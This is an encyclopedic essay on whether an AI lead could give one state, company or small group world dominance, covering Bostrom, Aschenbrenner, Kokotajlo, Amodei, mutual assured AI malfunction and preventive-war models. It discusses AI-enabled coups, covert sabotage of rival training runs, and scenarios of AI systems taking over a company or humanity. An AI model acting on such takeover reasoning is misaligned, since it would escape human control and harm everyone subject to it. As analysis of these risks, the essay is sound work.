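# Would whoever leads in AI rule the world? Concentration of power among a few AI leaders

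## What the claim says and what it assumes

The best-known wording of the claim that whoever leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will rule the world comes from Russian president Vladimir Putin, who said it to schoolchildren in a televised lesson on 1 September 2017. The idea is older than his remark. Some researchers, heads of AI companies and officials now hold a more detailed version, in which a large enough lead in advanced AI could give one country, company or small group power that nobody else can resist. Others think that trying to gain such power would ruin whoever attempted it, or that AI will spread too widely for anyone to hold it alone.

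The lesson was mostly about careers. In his opening remarks, which the Kremlin published as *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), Putin urged the pupils to choose a profession early and to outdo competitors abroad, some of whom had larger populations and better technology. He did not mention AI in them. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes the famous line in the English version from the Russian state broadcaster RT: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

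Some outlets took this as a threat. Meyer thought they had misread it, and the rest of what Putin said supports Meyer's reading. Putin added that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", according to the Associated Press's *Putin* (2017). GantNews reported that he wanted to keep a monopoly out of any particular "pair of hands" and promised that Russia, if it led in AI, would share its know-how with the world as it did its nuclear technology. He also expected that drones would fight future wars and that the side that lost its drones would have to surrender. By 2024 his emphasis had changed. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) describes course material based on a newer speech, in which he called for a "sovereign" Russian AI based on national algorithms and laws.

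Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded on Twitter on 4 September 2017: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo" (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*). He added that an AI, rather than a head of state, might start the war if it judged a preemptive strike the most likely way to win. Musk was worried about what competing for the prize Putin had described might lead to, and about whether the winner would be human.

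### Who "the leader" is

Putin did not say who or what would lead. AIwire, in *Putin*, guessed that the leader might be a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. It could also be a person, and it matters a great deal which is meant.

A country that leads has an army, a territory and the power to tax, and it can draw on every company within its borders. A company may build better systems but still depend on a government for permits, electricity and the protection of its property. The Express Tribune's *AI can trigger World War III* reports that when a Twitter user told Musk that only a corporation could develop such an AI, he replied that governments could take it at gunpoint if they needed to. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar point in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick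 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing the world's resources.

The leader could also be a president, a chief executive or a handful of people around one of them. For most of history no such group could rule alone, because it needed the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and engineers. KatjaGrace remarked in the same discussion that the United States might have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but that a small group inside the project would have found this hard. AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. An illegitimate seizure of power by this means is called an AI-enabled coup. So even if America leads in AI, Americans in general might have no say in how that lead is used.

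The United States and China matter most in this debate. Most of the leading frontier developers (companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their day) are American: OpenAI under Sam Altman, Anthropic under Dario Amodei, Google with its DeepMind laboratory under Demis Hassabis, Meta under Mark Zuckerberg, and Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include Alibaba and DeepSeek. All of them need compute, the chips and running time used to train and operate AI models, so chip suppliers such as Nvidia matter too.

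### What kind of AI, and what kind of advantage

The claim concerns AI systems far more capable than today's chatbots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at their level. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though some authors require it to match the combined intelligence of humanity.

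An intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI did the research that improves AI, might carry a developer quickly from AGI to superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the reasoning in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. A developer's lead is the number of months the second-best actor needs to reach what the best can do now, and faster research would make each of those months count for more progress. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would include as much progress as five years does now.

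Bostrom calls the prize a "decisive strategic advantage", which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). People who want their country to race for it seldom use the term. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these as the same thing, which seems fair as long as one remembers that military superiority, unlike world domination, comes in degrees.

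The advantage is relative to what others have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. So no level of AI capability is decisive in itself. It depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, and on what everyone else can use to resist, including old technology. A state with second-rate AI may still have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Preparation also matters. Christiano thought in 2014 that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict against an unprepared world, but that he would be quite surprised to find the world still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

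Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" is not a big enough gap, and points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political result it wanted. The essay's other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weak because no industrial country has had much to gain from forcing contact, as Mateusz partly concedes. The wars are better evidence, but the United States limited the force it used in them. Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends partly on how much loss its owner will accept or inflict, which the definition obscures.

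People on the other side often cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. In the 2014 reading group, some participants objected that disease, hostage-taking and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Another replied that an AI could also win by playing human factions against each other. The conquest seems to show that a small force with better technology can bring down an empire, but it is hard to say how much the technology contributed.

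A leader with such an advantage might also not use it. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. A member of the reading group argued that it could have bombed its way to world domination before the Soviet Union recovered. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. The United States did not try, perhaps because it lacked the wish or the confidence. Someone in the group also commented, drawing on Bostrom, that a government facing an even chance of supremacy or destruction would probably not take the gamble.

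If an actor did use its advantage to the full, the result might be what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one highest decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can effectively control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could come about peacefully, through the spread of shared values or a self-enforcing moral code. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may therefore choose not to form a singleton, and one can also arise without anyone having held such an advantage. Bostrom sees real benefits in a singleton, including an end to arms races. His chief worry is that people could not leave a bad singleton and no other state could overtake or invade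 it, as can happen with a bad state.

### Five steps from leading to ruling

Putin's sentence goes straight from "leader" to "ruler". At least five things have to be true in between.

1. One actor gets ahead in AI and stays ahead. A first place that lasts only until the runner-up catches up is of little use, unless the leader can do something irreversible in the meantime. Theft and imitation shorten leads. So do open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them.
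2. The lead turns into military or economic superiority. Better AI has to become better weapons, disabling cyberattacks, missile defences or a far larger economy, and some of that involves factories and field tests as well as thinking.
3. Rivals cannot stop this in time. They might steal the technology, sabotage the data centres, or shelter behind their nuclear weapons. They might also launch a preventive attack, that is, strike now to keep the leader from becoming too strong later.
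4. The leader keeps control of its AI. Otherwise there is loss of control, the case in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and cannot be corrected, and the human leader has won nothing.
5. The leader uses the advantage, and nobody inside can prevent it. Inside a state this means voters, courts, legislators and officers; inside a company, the board and the staff.

The whole claim is less likely to be true than any single step. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 17%. But the steps are related, and the estimate is only reliable if it takes that into account. For example, a very fast intelligence explosion would help with steps 1 and 3, because the leader could stay ahead more easily and rivals would have less time to react, but it would hurt with step 4, because the leader would have less time to find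 out whether its own systems do what it wants.

Mateusz divides the claim differently, into four theses about American policy: that AI could in principle confer a decisive strategic advantage, that American hegemony would be good, that the United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to build it is the country's best option even if rivals respond. That division suits the question of whether the United States should race. The five steps leave out whether anyone's rule would be good, and they apply equally to China, a company or a chief executive.

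### Four positions

People who hold the dominance view accept the chain of reasoning up to the point that the leader in AI could rule the world, and many of them hope their own side would use that power with restraint. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this view gained ground in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the belief that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

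Those who hold the self-defeat view answer that a bid to rule would ruin the bidder. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, under these same assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy.

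According to the diffusion view, AI spreads too widely for there to be one winner. *The great AI game* reports that open models consistently catch up with the frontier within months, which keeps advanced AI within reach of second-tier states. It also finds near-monopolies in several layers of the supply chain, so states with access to these models may still depend on a few suppliers.

Finally, proponents of the small-group view think the danger is that a few people inside a leading state or company could take power. They can assume less in the early steps than proponents of the dominance view, because such a group would have to overpower only its own country's institutions, not foreign armies, at least at first.

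| Step | Dominance view | Self-defeat view | Diffusion view | Small-group view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One actor gets ahead and stays ahead | Yes | Yes, for the sake of argument | No | Yes, at least over everyone else at home |
| 2. The lead brings military or economic superiority | Yes | Yes, for the sake of argument | Doubtful, since others have similar AI | Yes, but superiority at home is enough |
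| 3. Rivals cannot stop it in time | Yes | No, they may fight first | No, they keep up | Foreign rivals matter less |
| 4. The leader keeps control of its AI | Yes | Doubtful, and more so in a race | No common answer | Yes, with a few people in control |
| 5. The leader uses the advantage and nobody inside can prevent it | It could, if it chose | Possible, and a cost of winning | No common answer | Yes, this is the main fear |

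The table simplifies the views of the people it lists. Someone can consistently believe that no country will dominate the others and that a small group could still take control of one of them.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort opinion into three doctrines by what people expect AI to do. Under the dominance doctrine, the first to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or is left permanently powerless. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human work without overturning the basic economic and military order. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge.

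Amadori and colleagues' dominance doctrine is nearly the same as the dominance view. Their other categories match less well, because the fourfold division sorts views by who would end up with power and where the chain from leading to ruling breaks. Loss of control therefore has no column of its own; it is a failure at step 4 and one of the reasons for the self-defeat view. Adherents of the replacement doctrine, like believers in diffusion, deny that one actor will prevail. They do so because they doubt that AI will be powerful enough, whereas someone who believes in diffusion can expect very powerful AI in many hands. Amadori and colleagues treat coups by a small group as a complication of the dominance doctrine, since whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert the state that paid for it. A reader who fears a coup more than a foreign conqueror would want the two kept separate, because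 the remedies differ. A government that centralises AI development to stay ahead of its rivals also reduces the number of people a plotter has to win over.

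## The view that the first to build superintelligence could dominate the world

People who hold the dominance view think even a short lead in AI could be enough to dominate the world. They disagree about how short the lead could be, and about whether dominance requires a sudden leap in AI or only research speeding up in general.

### Bostrom's front-runner

Bostrom had reasons besides AI to expect a singleton. In his 2005 paper he judged it "more likely true than not" that life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence, because empires have also broken up, and there are far more sovereign states today than in 1945. Bostrom also thought that cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form, even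 if AI and better surveillance made others easier.

In his other route, which does not depend on the trend, someone makes a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and uses the resulting superiority to keep everyone else from catching up, above all in the technologies that matter for the leader's security. To make a temporary lead permanent, the leader may only need to block the runner-up's research, without conquering anyone at first. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

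In chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked when a front-runner would get that far ahead. He argued that this depends on how long the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes, compared with the gap between one project and the next. If the step takes hours or days, the front-runner will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen. The blog Productivity Readers, in its summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), states that a machine that becomes strongly superintelligent months before any other has a decisive strategic advantage, and may have enough time to deal with potential rivals and establish a singleton.

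The leader might still hold back, as the United States did after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought this precedent was a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do. An AI whose goals are always better served by more resources might not share a human government's caution, and a government advised by a superintelligence would be less uncertain about the outcome. Even a leader that didn't want to rule would have a defensive reason to act, because its rivals would otherwise soon have superintelligence too, and it could not know what they would do with it.

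### Aschenbrenner's case for months

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner turns this into an argument about the United States and China. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show the military advantage of a technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

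He then supposes that billions of automated scientists and engineers compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a one-year lead would equal a lead of ten years or more at the old pace, so a country two or three years ahead would have roughly the advantage the coalition had over Iraq. He expects the leading country's robot factories to produce enormous numbers of drones and missile interceptors, and he thinks that country could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

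The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. The coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war, fought mostly in open desert, and stopped without trying to take Baghdad. Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years. A lead of 20 or 30 years was enough to destroy an army in the field, but the 1991 war did not test whether it was enough to control the country.

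Aschenbrenner's claim that "mere months" could be decisive needs a separate argument, since at ten times the normal pace a four-month lead is worth only a little over three years. His argument relies on an intelligence explosion. If AI improves fast enough, a country a few months behind still has roughly human-level systems when the leader has substantially superhuman ones. The leader might not have to build much to exploit this. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down the armed forces of countries without superintelligence, and that small drone swarms or new biological weapons could threaten their leaders and populations. None of these requires re-equipping an army, which is slow, so he thinks a lead of months could be enough. This is also the part of his argument for which he has the least evidence. Nobody has ever shut down a great power's armed forces by hacking,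 and a government that saw the danger coming could disconnect the systems it most needed.

Aschenbrenner does not think the American lead is safe. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has, and he thought it could build larger data centres if it chose to. It could also steal the algorithms, and he thinks someone could pass on the essentials in a one-hour call. If Chinese spies stole the trained parameters of an AI that does AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion without training such a system itself. He concludes that the United States should lock down its laboratories and keep its data centres out of dictatorships.

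He wants a lead of about two years, for safety as well as victory. A country two months ahead would have to race through the most dangerous stage without stopping, while one two years ahead could spend six months making sure that it controlled its AI and still be first. He doubts that a treaty could provide the same time, because a signatory could secretly break it and gain a decisive advantage.

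Instead he would offer rivals a deal, but only once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the new weapons. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology in return for a ban on spreading the bomb.

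It is hard to see what would hold the United States to its promise, since by the time it made the offer, China would have no means of enforcing it. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with such power would feel a "terrible temptation" to use it, and he hopes the American constitutional tradition would be enough restraint. He also accepts that countries falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres while they still could. If they did, the United States would never make the offer.

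### What a lag of four months is worth

How much a lead of months matters depends on how AI capability grows. Suppose a single number A measures this capability, and the follower reaches each level L months after the leader.

If capability doubles every D months, the leader's advantage is

leader ÷ follower = 2^(L/D).

A leader four months ahead is then twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. In either case, the ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does.

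An intelligence explosion would follow a different curve. A simple equation for it is

dA/dt = cA^(1+b),

where c sets the overall pace and b, a number above zero, measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. With b at exactly zero, the equation gives steady doubling again. Otherwise its solution is

A(t) = [bc(T − t)]^(−1/b),

which grows without limit as the time t approaches a certain date T. The follower is now where the leader was L months ago, so dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

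leader ÷ follower = ((T − t + L) ÷ (T − t))^(1/b).

With b = 1 and a four-month lag, the ratio is 16/12, or 1.33, a year before T and 5 one month before T. The follower stays four months behind throughout, but the leader pulls away because more and more progress happens in each four-month period.

| Months before T | Lag of 4 months, b = 1 | Lag of 4 months, b = 0.5 | Lag of 1 month, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
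| 12 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 2 |

Oddly, weaker feedback (b = 0.5) gives the larger ratios. This is because the table is arranged by time remaining until T, and a curve with weaker feedback must already be rising faster at any given time before T to diverge on the same date.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula has to fail before T. Hardware is one likely reason. If AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips that factories can make only so fast, the explosion will slow to something like steady doubling. The follower will then go through the same burst four months later, and the ratio will fall again. If capability doubles once a year after the burst, a four-month lead makes the leader only 1.26 times as capable as the follower. So the leader might have a large advantage for only about four months, and it would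 have to do something irreversible in that time.

The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower instead keeps copying or stealing whatever the leader had a month earlier, the table's last column applies, and a month before T the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 instead of 5. But a follower with far fewer chips would not keep to the leader's curve and would fall further behind in both time and capability. Finally, A is not military power, and a fivefold advantage in it might win a war or make little difference.

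### Whether the gains leak to others

The economist Robin Hanson has long objected that the gains would spread to others, notably in a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI project might outrun everyone else. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry also sped up growth enormously, but the first people to adopt them did not keep the gains to themselves, because others copied the methods or traded for the products. He also expected progress in AI to come from many modest improvements made in many places rather than one great insight. A leading project would then get most of its improvements from outside, as its rivals do, and would find it very hard to outgrow the rest of the world.

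Yudkowsky replied that an AI that rewrites itself, unlike a farmer or a factory owner, can use a discovery at once within the same system, without selling or teaching it to anyone. This reply is good if the AI does most of the research and needs little from outside, but weaker if the AI must wait for chips that other companies design and make.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, tried to answer the objection without assuming any sudden leap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world if it chose.

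Kokotajlo began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. He inferred that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years before. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a 3-year lead should be decisive in a world that moves 10 times as fast, and a lead of 0.3 years (about four months) in one that moves 100 times as fast. He said that he was no historian, and the inference is loose, because a modern fleet sent back 30 years would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts that nobody yet made.

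Kokotajlo denied that the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. He thought a company could keep its secrets for a few years, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that would not speed up as much as the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to make its own. England's laws to keep its early industrial technology at home failed, but secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

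By early 2021 Kokotajlo had withdrawn a central part of this argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. He compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both are on the highway. The lag between projects stays fixed in the same way when every project keeps all its discoveries secret, and the growth equations assume this fixed lag.

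If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, its lead in discoveries grows only slightly while both it and its rivals progress much faster, so its lead in time shrinks sharply. Secrets that would give it a three-year lead at today's pace would give it less than four months if everyone were moving ten times as fast. Kokotajlo himself estimates that the leader would need about three years at that faster pace. Its proportional advantage would shrink as well. A project with 130 ideas is 30% ahead of one with 100, but after both have taken 900 more from public research it is only 3% ahead.

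So Hanson's objection succeeds if most progress is public, and people who hold the dominance view have to argue that this time much of it will not be. Kokotajlo guessed, without deriving the figure, that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. To his surprise, Christiano partly agreed, thinking that a major power might well pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. But Christiano doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, helped by better technology, rather than going to war with it. The company's own AI systems would already have taken over the company by then.

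He does not conclude that anyone should race. Kokotajlo and many co-authors later wrote "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence, which Lawfare discusses in a podcast. Under the plan, the United States and China would be extremely open about their AI research so that neither felt it had to race the other.

### The case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts much of the same reasoning and wants democracies to get ahead and stay there. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy or peace by itself, and worries that better propaganda and surveillance will help autocrats. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority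 as a stick, and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot for countries that supported it. He expects that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing and take the same bargain. The physicist Max Tegmark reports that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also uses the word "entente", and that the strategy has been gaining support in national security and AI safety circles.

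Amodei hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he would make offers from the start to build the coalition, which gives other countries something to gain before they have lost. But his plan still requires China to accept military inferiority, and he does not explain why China would wait while the coalition grew.

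In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which seemed to undermine the plan because it came close to American models at lower cost. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's underlying model was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was in line with the usual fall in prices. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

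If China could get that many chips, Amodei argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help make better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He considered export controls on chips the most important factor in which of these happened. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought trade on that scale could be hidden, but that $10 billion or $100 billion would be hard to hide.

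AI that helps to make better AI does not by itself make a lead last. In the growth equations, it widens the capability gap that a given lag produces, but the follower still reaches the leader's current level L months later. For the lead to last, the follower must also progress more slowly, which a shortage of chips could cause. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument explicitly. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and this advantage grows as AI does more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

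Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with estimates of at least several months when it wrote. If capability doubled every four months, the leader would be 8 to 64 times as capable as its rivals. Anthropic wants governments to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and punish distillation attacks, in which a company uses fraudulent accounts to collect a better model's answers and trains its own model on them. These are the kind of leaks Hanson had in mind. Anthropic says that they, along with Chinese talent, have kept the Chinese laboratories close, so by its own account the leaks have been large and a long American lead depends on stopping them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would gain commercially if governments followed its recommendations.

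Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas Anthropic expects the contest to continue. This view is more modest than Amodei's "eternal 1991", and much more modest than Bostrom's scenario, in which the leader only has to get far enough ahead once.

Amodei has nevertheless become more explicit about what a monopoly on advanced AI could make possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a very capable AI working at superhuman speed. He writes that if this country chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If one nation's military controlled such an AI country and no other nation had anything comparable, he argues, the others would be "outsmarted at every turn", as mice would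 be in a war with humans.

Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous potential owner of such power. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, and his list also includes AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies, which he wants to see win, use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He fears that even a democratic government could turn its army and intelligence services on its own citizens, because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

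## The view that a bid for dominance would defeat itself

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both hope that rivals will accept a bargain once the leader is far enough ahead. People who hold the self-defeat view doubt that the leader would get that far, because rivals who expect to be dominated may attack while they still can, and even if they don't, the leader may be unable to control the AI it was counting on for dominance, which would leave no human in charge.

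### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the first danger can help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival has reason to fear a race to superintelligence however it ends. If the leader keeps control of its AI, it can dominate the rival, and if it loses control, the AI may destroy them both. So they expect the rival to disable the project before it is finished. Since each side knows this about the other, neither should dare to attempt such a project. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

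A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI developers, which at most companies takes only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Next, hackers or blackmailed insiders could quietly corrupt the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The state could then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missiles against data centres, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary. They also think the rival has no good defence. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives that states already have, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

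The nuclear comparison is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an act that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to interrupt a gradual process that mostly happens inside computers, and it has to act before the process is complete.

One objection is that AI progress is hard to observe. Satellites can show buildings and power lines, but not whether the AI inside has started to do research by itself. A state that misjudges its rival's progress may attack needlessly or too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list watching rival projects among the "wicked problems", open-ended ones that no technical fix will settle. They reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it was building a dangerous model, but admit that this is speculative.

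It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to leave ordinary consumer services alone. The clearest line they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the work of AI research without people. But companies are automating their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross it. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend sabotage that looks like an ordinary bug, because it causes less diplomatic trouble. But a government whose training run failed would then not know whether to blame a rival, and sabotage doesn't deter anyone if the victim doesn't recognise it.

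Finally, sabotage may only delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Iran carried on enriching uranium, and in 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the stand-off would not last for decades, and intend the delay to give states time to build up inspections. They think states could then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. But the plan then depends on states that have spent years preparing to sabotage each other cooperating on the most sensitive technology they have.

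### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

Better information would help with some of these problems, but it might not prevent a war. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that two states can know everything about each other and still fight if one is about to become much stronger, because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it no longer needs to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies his work to AI.

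In an example with invented numbers, a leader and a rival dispute an income of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything, and the war costs each 15. Each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so both would do better to split the income equally, for 50 each.

Now suppose that after one year the leader will have AI that cuts the rival's chance of winning a war to 10%. By then 90 of the income will be left, and the rival would expect 9 − 15 = −6 from fighting, so it would not fight and the leader could keep the whole 90. Before then, the leader can hand over at most the first year's 10. The rival attacks because it expects 35 from war and at most 10 from peace.

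This is bad for both of them. The leader would rather give the rival 40 over the ten years than fight, because the remaining 60 is more than it expects from war, and the rival would accept. But the leader would have no reason to keep giving after the first year, and the rival knows this, so the deal fails even though neither side is mistaken about anything.

Two changes to the numbers would prevent the war. If fighting cost the rival more than 40, it would prefer even being dominated for certain to war. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost that much, unless the leader could disarm the other side first. The rival might also doubt that the shift was coming. If the two would keep splitting the income equally without a shift, peace is worth 50 to the rival in that case and 5 if the shift happens. The rival then attacks only if it thinks the chance of a shift is above one in three.

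Estimates of the likelihood of an actual preventive attack differ widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and co-authors, who judged such an attack unlikely in 2025, at the low extreme. The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues mention fit the low estimate better. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack happened. The United States did bomb Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

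A government worried about AI would also face more uncertainty than those governments did, because everyone knew that atomic bombs worked. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy other countries' independence.

However, an open attack is only the most extreme step in the escalation that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Covert sabotage is a far smaller undertaking than war, so a government could think war unlikely and still expect sabotage, which might then escalate. A rival also might not need to strike the leader's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the West depends on Taiwan for the most advanced AI chips and that a Chinese invasion would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI. According to *Superintelligence and the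 Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

### Winning the race and losing control

Even if rivals do nothing, the leader still has to control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues identify the assumption that it can as what separates people who expect the leader to dominate from people who expect humanity to lose control. Paul Christiano challenged that assumption in the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible, and later led safety at the American government's main AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

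In a text published with Wiblin, Christiano says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions that humans make today. A president trying to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

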